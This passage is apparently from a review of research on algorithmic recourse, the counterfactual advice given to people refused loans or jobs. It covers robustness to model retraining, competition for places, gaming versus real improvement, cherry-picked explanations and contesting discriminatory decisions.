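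Averaging over similar people did better in a smaller simulation where the unrecorded influences weren't simply added on. It worked for everyone, while averaging over equations worked for 95%. Which approach is better for a real applicant also depends on why her balance differs from what her salary predicts. Her own past is the best guide if the reason is a lasting habit, but similar people are a better guide if it was a one-off event that may not recur before she reapplies.

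### When the direction of cause is unknown

Both of these methods need a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others. They also assume that no unrecorded factor affects two features at once. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases where the data fit several graphs equally well. In its example, a mortgage applicant has too much debt and too little saved. People with more savings tend to have less debt, but it isn't clear from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt directly takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because neither amount then depends on which way the effect runs.

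Li and colleagues search for the easiest action that works under every causal graph that fits the data. Sometimes no such action exists, and the applicant gets no advice, even though some action would work for her under the true graph. They therefore also tried requiring an action to work under only a chosen share of the graphs.

The looser rule can do more harm than good. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 applicants, the strict rule produced advice for 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. When the rule required success under 80% of the graphs, 436 people got advice, but it worked for only 184. The number of people who would have made the effort for nothing rose from 90 to 252, even though the advice for all 436 had passed a fresh check against the estimated models. With 20 possible graphs, the 80% rule allows an action to fail under up to four of them, and the true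 graph can be one of those where it fails.

The looser rule helped in a simulated loan study in which each action raised a single feature. When applicants could increase their savings directly, the strict rule produced advice for more than 90% of them, and nearly all of it worked. When they couldn't, and there were eight possible graphs, it produced advice for only 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring the advice to work in half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more people succeeded in total.

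Li and colleagues stress that the share of graphs is not a probability that the advice will work. They recommend reporting the share along with the graphs under which the action fails. The mortgage applicant would then learn that the advice works only if saving more reduces her debt, and she may well know whether it does.

### What this particular person can change

The methods so far use the same assumptions for everyone about what people can change, so they miss personal limits such as having to care for a disabled parent. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking each person what they can change before computing any advice. The person marks the features they can't change at all, which the search keeps fixed, and ranks or scores the others by difficulty. The search penalizes changes to the harder features more heavily.

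They tested this on simulated loan applicants who could change at most four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They had no data on real people's limits, so they drew the limits at random. One method was given the true equations and could recommend only files at least as typical of the data as the person's own. It found working advice for 95.9% of people who could change all four features, 79.6% of those who could change three, 53.9% of those who could change two, and 22% of those who could change one.

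A faster method, a neural network trained to give advice to everyone, favored typical files but did not require them. It found advice that reversed the decision for 83.6% of people with one changeable feature, but only 25.8% of its recommended files were as typical as the originals. The average size of the changes in successful advice stayed about the same in either case, though this average leaves out everyone for whom the search found nothing.

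Rankings did less damage. Without them, the network's advice to 85.2% of people involved changing the feature they most wanted to leave alone. With one way of converting rankings into costs, this fell to 2.9%, and almost all the advice still reversed the decision. But a ranking can't show that a change is impossible. Someone who ranks income last because she can't earn more might still be advised to earn more, so the form has to let her say that she can't.

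Ignoring personal limits can also hide unfairness between groups. Budde and colleagues gave their simulated applicants a race that had no effect on any feature or on the decision. They then made white applicants much more likely to be able to change income and savings, and other applicants more likely to be able to change only the loan's size and length. This produced gaps between the groups in cost and typicality, which a comparison that assumed everyone could change everything would have missed. The example is artificial, but people with less money plausibly have fewer options. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could take on part of the burden, but note that people who expect help would have a reason to exaggerate their limits.

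### Supplying information the model lacks

Some refused people could get a better result by supplying missing information, without changing anything in their lives. An applicant may leave out information because it is private, hard to find or slow to gather, and the model then judges her on an incomplete file. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) studies which missing item she should supply next.

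A new item of information may help by itself, but it may also make a different change effective. Suppose an applicant had a large hospital bill last year. The bill alone is not evidence of how reliable she is. If the bank also learns that she made several late payments, the bill becomes relevant, because it could explain them without her being unreliable. Galwaduge and Samarabandu prove that one feature can matter to a prediction only when the model also has another. Their method looks for items that could create new ways to get approved and weighs them against the effort of supplying them.

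In a dataset on home equity credit, one person with an incomplete file had no counterfactual. Once the number of seriously overdue debts on that person's record was added, raising the number of accounts in good standing from 39 to 42 was enough to reverse the refusal. Across the seven datasets, the method selected far fewer missing items to collect than three existing methods that choose items to improve the prediction. On the home equity data, it selected an average of 4, compared with about 18 for the others. On Give Me Some Credit, however, it found almost no counterfactuals, because none of the few features it identified as relevant could easily reverse a decision.

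Advice based on an incomplete file may stop working when the rest of the information arrives. Galwaduge and Samarabandu therefore calculate how confident the model must be before a person relies on early advice. At one setting, they can be 95% confident that the full file would overturn the prediction or the advice for no more than 20%, on average, of the people who stop supplying information at that point. This limit applies to the group, so an individual applicant's risk may be higher or lower. Some combinations of model and dataset were too risky to meet the limit, and others had too few records to show that they met it.

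This guarantee covers only the model's output for information that already exists, not what happens when the person acts. Galwaduge and Samarabandu don't model the effects of one feature on another, but look for counterfactuals that resemble real people. An applicant could supply every item the bank asks for, receive advice that meets that standard, and still be refused the loan because the new job used up her savings.

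## Will the promised outcome still hold when the person reapplies?

An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank learns that she would have got the loan with a balance of $30,000. She takes a year to save the other $5,000, and in that time the bank retrains its model, which now multiplies savings by 4.8 instead of 5. Her score is $75,000 + 4.8 × $30,000 = $219,000, and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was true only of the rule the bank was using when it wrote to her.

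### When the bank retrains its model

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice still works after a model is retrained. They trained a model on one set of records and found a counterfactual for each person it refused. They then trained the same kind of model on a second set and counted how many of the counterfactual files it refused. Their pairs of datasets were bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, school grades from Jordan and Kuwait, and the German credit records before and after a correction. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that failed when found with the 2017 search for the nearest accepted file.

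| Model | Bail | School grades | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

The two logistic regression models for bail were both accurate (94% and 95.4%), but the second refused almost every file that the first would have accepted. No type of model was safe on all three datasets. Advice that took causes into account could also fail. On the German data, it failed for 96% of people with a random forest but for nobody with logistic regression. The school results are least relevant to loans, because each country had only about 125 pupils and moving from Jordan to Kuwait is a bigger change than most lenders face.

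Counterfactuals are fragile because the search stops at the nearest accepted file, which lies on the decision boundary or just past it. Rawal and colleagues proved that cheaper changes are more likely to fail, assuming that the boundary is as likely to move one way as the other. For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ towards the accepted side, they calculate that the share of failures is

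1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the counterfactuals clear the old boundary. If the boundary moves by exactly that distance, 63% of them fail.

One remedy is to aim further past the boundary, as the ROAR method from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) does. Such methods usually plan for the worst model for the applicant within a chosen distance of the present one. Suppose retraining could cut each weight in the loan rule by up to a tenth. If both weights fall by a tenth, the applicant's salary adds only $67,500 to her score and she needs $157,500 / 4.5 = $35,000 in the bank, so she has to save $10,000 instead of $5,000. If only one weight can fall, the worst case for her is a cut to the savings weight, and she needs $33,333.

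Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, studied how much of this extra change is avoidable. Their method finds the best possible answer for logistic regression and similar models when the total change in the weights is limited. The worst model then differs from the present one in a single weight, so they solve two problems for each feature, one with its weight raised and one with it lowered, and keep the best answer. They measure a "price" that adds the size of the person's change to a penalty for falling short under the worst model.

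Tests of the method used German credit records and small-business loans. With logistic regression, allowing every weight to shift at once increased the change required of applicants by 14% to 210%. ROAR, which can return a poor answer, required 21% to 2,500% more change than the best answer to the same problem. With neural networks, no method produced advice that always held in the worst case.

All of these methods require someone to guess how much the model will change, and the applicant has to meet the safety margin even if it never does. The bank could carry the risk instead by promising to judge her under the old rule if she reapplies within a year. Rawal and colleagues argue that a lender has to honor its advice or lose its credibility. The promise would cost the bank money if its new model is better, since it would lend to people it now considers too risky. But the bank is better placed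 to carry that risk because it knows how often it changes its models.

Even if the decision rule stayed the same, the advice could fail because her own circumstances changed. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody can find optimal counterfactual advice unless the world is fully deterministic. In their simulations, advice held up better if it took account of trends in the data.

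### When equally accurate models disagree

A bank that retrains its model on the same data can get a different model, because training often involves random choices. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Jabbari (2026, *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*) asked how often a refused person could make one change that would satisfy all of these models.

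On the German credit data, he trained 24 linear models of similar accuracy and let each person change their file by a total of two standard deviations. On average, 92.5% of people could reach a file that a given model accepted. For 64.4% of people, every one of the 24 models accepted some file within reach, though not necessarily the same one. Only 57.2% could reach a file that all 24 accepted. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore came from people for whom at least one model accepted no file within reach, and the rest came from people who could satisfy each model separately but not all of them with the same file. When he raised the limit to five standard deviations, his method found a file that all the models accepted for 99.7% of people.

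Jabbari's method works like a game between two players. One player looks for the change that best satisfies a weighted mixture of the models, and the other then gives more weight to the models that would still reject the person. After many rounds, this tends to produce a change after which none of the models would strongly reject the person.

The method protects people only against the models on the list. In another test on the German data, Jabbari used 12 neural networks, then checked the advice on 50 others trained with different random starts and subsets of the features. A method that looks for the smallest change accepted by all 12 networks succeeded for 94% of people on those 12, but for nobody on all 50 new ones. Jabbari's own method also succeeded for 94% on the original 12, and for 20% on all 50 new ones. Requiring all 50 to agree is a strict test, since a bank will use only one of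 them, but the smallest change that satisfies a list of models evidently leaves little margin for other models.

### When places are limited

The threshold can also move because of other applicants, when a decision-maker can accept only a fixed number of people. Suppose a company interviews the four highest scorers, who have 90, 85, 80 and 70 points, and tells the next two that 71 would have got them an interview. The advice is correct for each of them alone. But if both reach 71, only one can take the fourth place from the applicant with 70, and the other has made the effort for nothing.

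Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studied this problem on four real and two simulated datasets. The scoring model stayed the same, but the threshold rose as people followed the advice. People who followed advice aimed at the old threshold put in effort but were barely more likely to succeed than people who did nothing. Advice that aimed higher worked better. On income records from California, when the limit on how far people could move was raised from 0.25 to 1.5, the share of refused people who later got in rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61, so tailoring the targets to each person was not worth the extra effort there.

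Competition also limits what any advice can achieve. If there are places for 40% of applicants, at most two-thirds of the 60% who are rejected can get in when they reapply, and only if they displace everyone who succeeded the first time.

Some people are therefore better off without advice. In one simulated population, Jabbari's policy chose whom to advise, and 13.9% of the refused people got in. Giving the same targets to everyone who could reach them raised the share who got in only to 14.4%, and more than doubled the effort wasted on failed attempts. But choosing whom to advise can be unfair. Among people in a US income dataset who could have reached the old threshold, the policy advised 83.9% of the men and 66.7% of the women. The men's chances rose by about 23 percentage points and the women's by about 11.

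These results probably apply more to jobs and university places than to loans, since a bank can usually lend to one more good borrower. They also assume that everyone who gets advice follows it. When only half followed it, the success rate on the German data fell by a third rather than by half, because those who followed it faced less competition.

### When the advice changes the model

Advice can also fail because following it changes the patterns in the data. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. In past data, good candidates often have a master's degree in the subject, or are self-taught and active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The company could advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post regularly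 on GitHub.

The degree teaches her software engineering, so later models will probably still count it in her favor. GitHub activity is easy to fake because some tools post daily contributions automatically. If many applicants use these tools, activity stops being a sign of skill, and the retrained model may ignore it.

Suppose 100 applicants have no degree but a busy GitHub profile, and 80 of them are qualified. The company interviews any group in which at least half are qualified, so it interviews all 100. Another 100 applicants, of whom only 10 are qualified, then follow the advice and run the tool. Now only 90 of the 200 people with busy profiles, or 45%, are qualified. The retrained model rejects all of them, including the 80 qualified people whose profiles were genuine.

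Getting the degree is an improvement, meaning it changes the quality the model tries to predict, here skill as an engineer. Running the tool is gaming, which changes only the prediction. In lending, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Gaming in this sense does not require an intent to deceive, since a person may follow a bank's advice in good faith and be no more likely to repay.

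### Three kinds of advice

König and colleagues compare three ways of choosing what to recommend. In the table, x is the person's present file, x′ is an altered file and a is an action. L is 1 if she is qualified, and L̂ is 1 if the model accepts her. A superscript p marks her features (X) or her qualification after she acts, and t is the minimum probability of success required of a recommendation.

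| Method | Finds the lowest | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | cost(x, x′) | L̂(x′) = 1 |
| Causal recourse | cost(x, a) | P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | cost(x, a) | P(Lᵖ = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |

Causal recourse accounts for side effects, but the conditions in the first two rows concern only the model's decision, so both methods would recommend the GitHub tool if it were easier than getting a degree. The third method requires that the person will probably be qualified after acting. Posting on GitHub can't make someone qualified, because in this example activity is an effect of skill, not a cause.

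### The condition under which advice undermines itself

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts every file that the original accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They proved that the retrained model gives those files the same probabilities as before exactly when

P(Lᵖ = 1, given Xᵖ = x and she acted on advice) = P(Lᵖ = 1, given Xᵖ = x and she did not)

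Under the equation, two people with the same file are equally likely to be qualified, even if one of them got that file by following advice. With the GitHub tool, the left side is 10% and the right side is 80%. The equation is sufficient but not necessary, because the advice also keeps working if people who followed it are more likely to be qualified than others with the same file.

If no unrecorded factor affects two variables at once, the equation can fail for only two reasons. One is that the advice is to change an effect of the quality, such as GitHub activity. The other is that the advice or the decision to refuse depends on an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

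For the second reason, even advice to get a degree can undermine itself. In König and colleagues' example, half the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unrecorded level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified.

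The model accepts graduates, 55% of whom are qualified, and non-graduates who are active on GitHub, all of whom are qualified. It rejects only non-graduates who aren't active, and all of them have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, about 18% of the group. Once they make up a fifth of the people with a degree and GitHub activity, the qualified share of that group falls to about 48%. The threshold is 50%, so the retrained model rejects everyone in that group, including people who had their degrees from the start. The degree did help, but the original model had rejected the people least likely to benefit from it.

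König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes avoids this problem if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that the unrecorded influences change between applications, as they might if the weather affects a person's mood on the day of an assessment. The second is that a person's old and new files give the same information about those influences, which is true for many simple equations. Advice to change effects can fail even under these assumptions.

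### How often the advice failed in experiments

They tested the three methods on five simulated populations and one based on real data about students' first-year college grades. Each population had one cause and one effect of the quality the model predicted. They took people the original model had refused, had them all follow the advice, and retrained the model on data in which a third came from people who had followed it. The table shows how many percentage points the acceptance rate for people who followed the advice fell when the retrained model replaced the original.

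| Population | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | 94 | 93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 81 | 0 |

König and colleagues made it easier to change the effect than the cause, so that the first two methods would recommend changing the effect. The results therefore show how badly such advice can fail, but they don't measure how often real lenders give it. For the college result, they assumed a causal graph, fitted linear equations to the students' data and simulated how people would respond, so no student actually followed any advice. In the fourth population, people who followed a counterfactual were on average 16 percentage points less likely to be qualified than others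 with the same file, but this rarely pushed them below the threshold.

Earlier simulations instead treated people who follow advice as members of the favorable class. *Quantifying the Endogenous Domain and Model Shifts Induced by the DiCE Generator* (Buszydlik, 2022) found that, under this assumption, both the data and the retrained models were likely to shift. In the example from *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, the boundary moves away from the favorable class over repeated rounds, so the model becomes more lenient, while in the GitHub example it becomes stricter. The direction a real model would move depends on whether the people who follow the advice turn out to be qualified.

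Avasarala and colleagues studied whether repeated retraining ever settles on a stable model, meaning one that retraining would reproduce after people had responded to it. For scores that are weighted sums, they proved that repeated retraining gets close to such a model if changes are hard enough for people to make that each round shifts the data only a little. If changes are easy, the proof does not apply, and the requirements may keep shifting as applicants try to meet them. The analysis also requires knowing how each action affects both a person's features and the quality being scored.

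### What advice does to the lender's accuracy

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, looked at the problem from the lender's side. A counterfactual moves a person to the decision boundary, where a good model is least certain. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 10 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 10 mistakes. All 100 then follow the advice, reach the boundary and get loans.

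Fokkema and colleagues consider two extreme cases. In the compliant case, each person becomes as likely to repay as other people with the same new file. At the boundary that means half of them repay, and the bank makes 50 mistakes. In the defiant case, nobody's chance of repaying changes, and the bank makes 90 mistakes. They proved that when the bank uses the most accurate model possible, advice of this kind always increases mistakes, even in the compliant case. The increase there is

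½ × P(refused and acts on advice) − P(refused, acts on advice and would have repaid anyway)

which in the example is 50 − 10 = 40 more mistakes per 100 refused people. In one simulated population, the error rate rose from 10% to about 31% in the compliant case, and it would have been 50% in the defiant case. The result also holds for models that are only close to the best possible, provided that most of the people who act were correctly refused.

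They also tested this on real data, assuming the compliant case. They couldn't observe people's outcomes after changing, so they estimated them with a separate model. On census income data, using the 2017 search, the error rate rose for eight of ten models, for example from 21% to 30% with logistic regression. It fell from 15% to 5% with one model made of decision trees. The results on the Give Me Some Credit data were too noisy to be conclusive.

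Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial and that researchers should reconsider whether to offer it in its present form. This conclusion is too strong for the compliant case, because the error rate counts a correct refusal as just as good as a repaid loan, although a bank earns nothing from the refusal. If the bank sets its threshold where the expected profit on a loan is zero, it loses nothing on average by lending to someone who really moves to the boundary. In the example, 50 people repay loans they wouldn't otherwise have got, but 50 others default, which can do them serious harm. The defiant case is bad for the bank, since 90 of its 100 new borrowers default.

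A bank that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its threshold in advance to offset their improvement. Suppose it knows that refused applicants can add up to $25,000 to their scores, and it raises the threshold from $225,000 to $250,000. People who would have qualified under the old threshold can still get loans, but those with scores between the two figures have to raise them first. The applicant with a score of $200,000 can reach $225,000, but the bank still refuses her.

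Fokkema and colleagues proved that in the defiant case, this strategy leaves the bank's best achievable accuracy the same as it would have been without advice. The bank spends money giving advice and applicants put effort into following it, but neither gains. In the compliant case, the bank can gain because the same people get loans but some of them have become safer borrowers. A bank therefore has a reason to offer advice only when following it makes applicants more likely to repay.

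### Advising people to change only real causes

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) proposed limiting advice to changes that actually improve the quality the model predicts, and König and colleagues recommend that lenders do this. The bank benefits because people who follow the advice are more likely to repay. Applicants as a group also benefit, because the advice is much less likely to stop working once many of them have followed it. If the model is accurate, a person who becomes qualified will very probably be accepted.

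Recommending only changes that make repayment more likely removes options for an individual applicant, often the easiest ones. If she reapplied before the bank retrained its model, a change that affected only the prediction would still get her the loan. People who can change very little lose the most, since the one feature they can alter may be an effect of repayment rather than a cause. The bank also needs to know what causes people to repay, which is harder than knowing how their features affect each other, and it sees repayment only among the people it lent to.

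The rule also fails people who are already qualified but whose files don't show it. Suppose a skilled programmer keeps all her code private. Publishing it on GitHub would not make her a better engineer, so it counts as gaming under the definition, and advice limited to improvement would never include it. But publishing the code is honest, and it would help the company reach the right decision. If she were told to get a master's degree instead, she would waste two years.

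A company could go further and stop its model from using effects, which would remove both reasons why advice can undermine itself. König and colleagues warn that this may make the model much less accurate. Lenders could lose a lot of accuracy, because much of a credit file consists of effects. Late payments, for example, are more often a result of money trouble than its cause.

A bank could tell an applicant which changes would reverse the decision today, including those that wouldn't make her more likely to repay, and mark the ones it expects to still count after it retrains its model. It could also promise to honor the marked changes for a year under the old rule. That promise is fairly cheap if the changes make her more likely to repay, but it could be ruinous if thousands of people can meet the terms by running a tool overnight.

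## Who picks the counterfactual, and can it help to overturn a wrong decision?

An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank is refused a loan that she would have got with a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. If the bank tells her only about the salary, the explanation is true, but she may spend years looking for a better job when she could have saved another $5,000 instead. She has no way of knowing from the explanation that a higher balance would also have been enough.

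The bank's choice matters even more if its records missed one of her accounts and she really has $32,000. She will see the mistake at once if the bank tells her that $30,000 would have been enough, but not if it tells her about the salary.

### What a lender decides when it explains

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat counterfactuals and the principal reasons in US refusal letters as one kind of explanation, because both pick out a few features and leave out the rest. They list four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations are useful:

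- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- Lenders can compare changes in different features by looking only at how those features vary in the training data.
- The explanation can ignore decisions made elsewhere in the person's life.
- The model stays the same, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two outcomes.

Lenders break the last of these assumptions when they retrain their models. A model that would lend to someone only if she earned less also breaks it. The assumption about the rest of a person's life has received less attention. Suppose the applicant receives a benefit that stops when her savings pass a limit. Saving another $5,000 might get her the loan but end her benefit, and the bank's model would not show this.

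The most useful counterfactual can also depend on time. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a man could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If getting a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he may as well wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job, income is the right feature to mention, although the move would also reduce his length of employment.

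A bank that wants to mention the right feature therefore has to decide what is best for the applicant, which Barocas and colleagues call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". It could ask him about his plans and circumstances instead, but he would then have to give up some privacy to get advice that respects his wishes. The bank may also choose a feature that serves its own interests. If it wants more deposits, for example, it has a reason to mention savings.

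Wachter and colleagues suggested that a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. A longer list leaves the bank less to choose, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough counterfactuals will reveal the model. Two are enough to reveal the salary-and-balance rule to anyone who knows it is a weighted sum, because the straight line through a $75,000 salary with $30,000 in the bank and a $100,000 salary with $25,000 is the whole decision boundary. A weighted sum of 30 features would take 30 such points, and a model made of many decision trees would usually take far more.

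### Hiding one true reason behind another

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application a bank's model rejects mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger. They would also have got it if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. The second counterfactual tells the applicant what to change, but a bank that gives only that one hides the main reason for the rejection, which the applicant could have complained about.

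Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of motivated search explanation hacking. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can look for one that suits it and even give different ones to different people. The comparison is apt, except that p-hacking often produces false results, while every counterfactual found this way is true of the model. Checking the bank's statement against the model will therefore find no error.

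In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking. They count a counterfactual as cherry-picked if the provider's own procedure would have ranked another one higher. In their opening example, Bob says he prefers explanations that change few features. His model would have accepted Alice if she had been a man, but he tells her that she needed to earn €10,000 more and work for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted, without ever learning that her gender counted.

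A provider can also change how it ranks counterfactuals after seeing them. Hinns and colleagues describe a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. If the provider ranks counterfactuals by the number of features changed, the top one changes her from a woman to a man and raises her income to €28,000. If it ranks them by a common measure of distance, the top one changes her age to 31, her job to permanent and her income to €26,000. Both rankings are defensible, so an auditor who sees only the one based on distance has no obvious reason to object.

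They then used census income data and a random-search version of DiCE to simulate a provider that secretly avoided any change to sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the random seeds and the ranking the provider claimed to use. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, the auditor could see that some of its explanations weren't the best available. When it claimed to rank by number of changes, the explanations for the first ten people all looked consistent, but when the auditor checked 100 people, eight explanations were worse than they should have been.

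Cherry-picked explanations don't reliably look worse. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with different random settings. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. They conclude that regulators should agree on standard methods for each field, and that providers should declare their settings in advance. Even then, an auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly knows only that the declared procedure could have produced it, and the provider may have tried many others first.

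Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also want developers to register their assumptions and methods in advance and stick to them, even when the user dislikes the result. Their main remedy is to give every decision an explanation of its core reasons, with any advice given separately and labelled as a recommendation. Such an explanation would have told the 65-year-old about the role of age. But they don't offer a method for finding the core reasons, and they accept that counterfactuals may be badly suited to finding them. Choosing the closest counterfactual doesn't solve this, because which one is closest depends on how the lender measures distance. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the more modest proposal of issuing a card that helps people interpret the output of an explanation method. One of its two worked examples covers counterfactuals for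 loan decisions.

If explanations earned money, companies would be more tempted to choose the ones that suit them. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform on which advertisers bid to place offers beside explanations. A rejected job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview with Python on her CV could see an advertisement for a programming course. Greene and colleagues think this might persuade companies to explain decisions they now leave unexplained. They also warn of "spam explanations", which include unnecessary features to raise their price. If colleges bid more than savings banks, an explanation for an applicant who needs $5,000 in her account may also mention a master's degree. Requiring companies to choose the explanation before bidding starts would remove much of the danger, though they could still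 favor methods that tend to produce lucrative advice.

### Should the refused person have to change?

The moral case for recourse rests on people's need to plan. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, whose 2020 paper Sullivan and Kasirzadeh quote, argue that people's goals depend on chains of smaller plans. Someone who wants to raise children near a good school may need a house there, a mortgage to buy it and savings to get the mortgage. She can plan this only if she knows which steps will work. They argue that recourse is worth more than one reversed decision because a person who has it could get decisions reversed in many different circumstances.

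Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue from the capability approach, a theory associated with the economist Amartya Sen that judges how well people are doing by the real options they have to live in ways they value. Advice on getting a loan adds to a person's options only if she can follow it, so she should get varied suggestions that suit different budgets and deadlines. They also argue that recourse is a matter of recommendation, not explanation. This distinction is helpful because a recommendation can be excellent without mentioning the main reason for the refusal, which the bank still owes her.

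Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that advice of this kind can shift responsibility onto the wrong person. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer broke regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. The tenants could follow this advice in their next apartments, but the answer would still be outrageous. Similarly, a bank might tell a teacher that it would have given her a loan if she were an engineer. This ignores the cost of retraining and any discrimination she might face, and makes the refusal look like a result of her career choice.

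The objection is strong when the refusal was unfair or mistaken, but much weaker when a bank correctly refuses someone who owes too much. She is better off knowing how much debt to repay, and withholding that advice would not make the bank any more responsible. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't oppose giving such advice, but they deny that it is the best explanation a person can get. They point out that knowing the real reason also helps her plan, even if she learns only that an option is closed. The argument from planning still holds, but it doesn't justify offering advice in place of a way to complain.

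### Changing the next decision or overturning the last one

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes that explanations can serve. Justification concerns whether an institution should use a model, which experts have to establish from the model's record across everyone it judges. Recourse and contestation both concern one person's decision. Recourse starts from the assumption that the model was right. A person who contests a decision believes it was wrong, so she and the institution are opponents, and the institution may prefer that she doesn't find the error.

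They define contestability as giving a person information to use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to win it.

Their main example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. A discrimination lawsuit followed. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have been offered an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it had little bearing on his ability to do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that it had not affected his work, but another applicant could receive the same counterfactual and have no such reports.

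Some counterfactuals can be evidence against a decision by themselves. Huang and Grote imagine that Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure, so an ordinary search would return it. Kenji can use it to plan, but only the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for a complaint. Most features that an employer shouldn't consider, such as race, sex and age, are ones people can't change, and developers of recourse methods deliberately exclude such features. A method that gives good advice therefore tends to leave out the evidence of discrimination.

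Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it isn't the closest. They are right, because the size of the change to his file doesn't affect whether the employer was allowed to consider race. For the same reason, they reject Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy as insufficient for contesting a decision. A person who would have been accepted with a different race and everything else the same has a complaint, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection.

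Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that counterfactuals about race always make sense. They argue that race is a social category, and that changing it while holding everything else fixed may require an incoherent theory of what race is. This is a serious problem for claims about how Kenji's life would have gone if he had been white, since his school, neighborhood and work history might all have been different, but it is less of a problem for claims about the model. If the employer changes one entry in his file and the rejection becomes an offer, that entry affected the model's decision.

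The number of counterfactuals to check can grow quickly. A model might still reject a black woman if she were white, and also if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test the combinations as well as the single changes. With *n* features that each have one alternative value, there are

2ⁿ − 1

combinations, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote treat this as a serious cost. It would be if a person had to read all the results, but an employer's computer can easily run a thousand altered files and report only those that reverse the decision.

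Proxies are a harder problem. In a segregated city, a ZIP code can stand in for race, and if the model doesn't take race as an input, nobody can test the effect of changing it. Someone could change the ZIP code instead, but the employer may have an innocent reason for using it. A single counterfactual also doesn't show that a model disadvantages a group overall, and a model that does so hasn't necessarily harmed every member.

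### A mistake somewhere nearby

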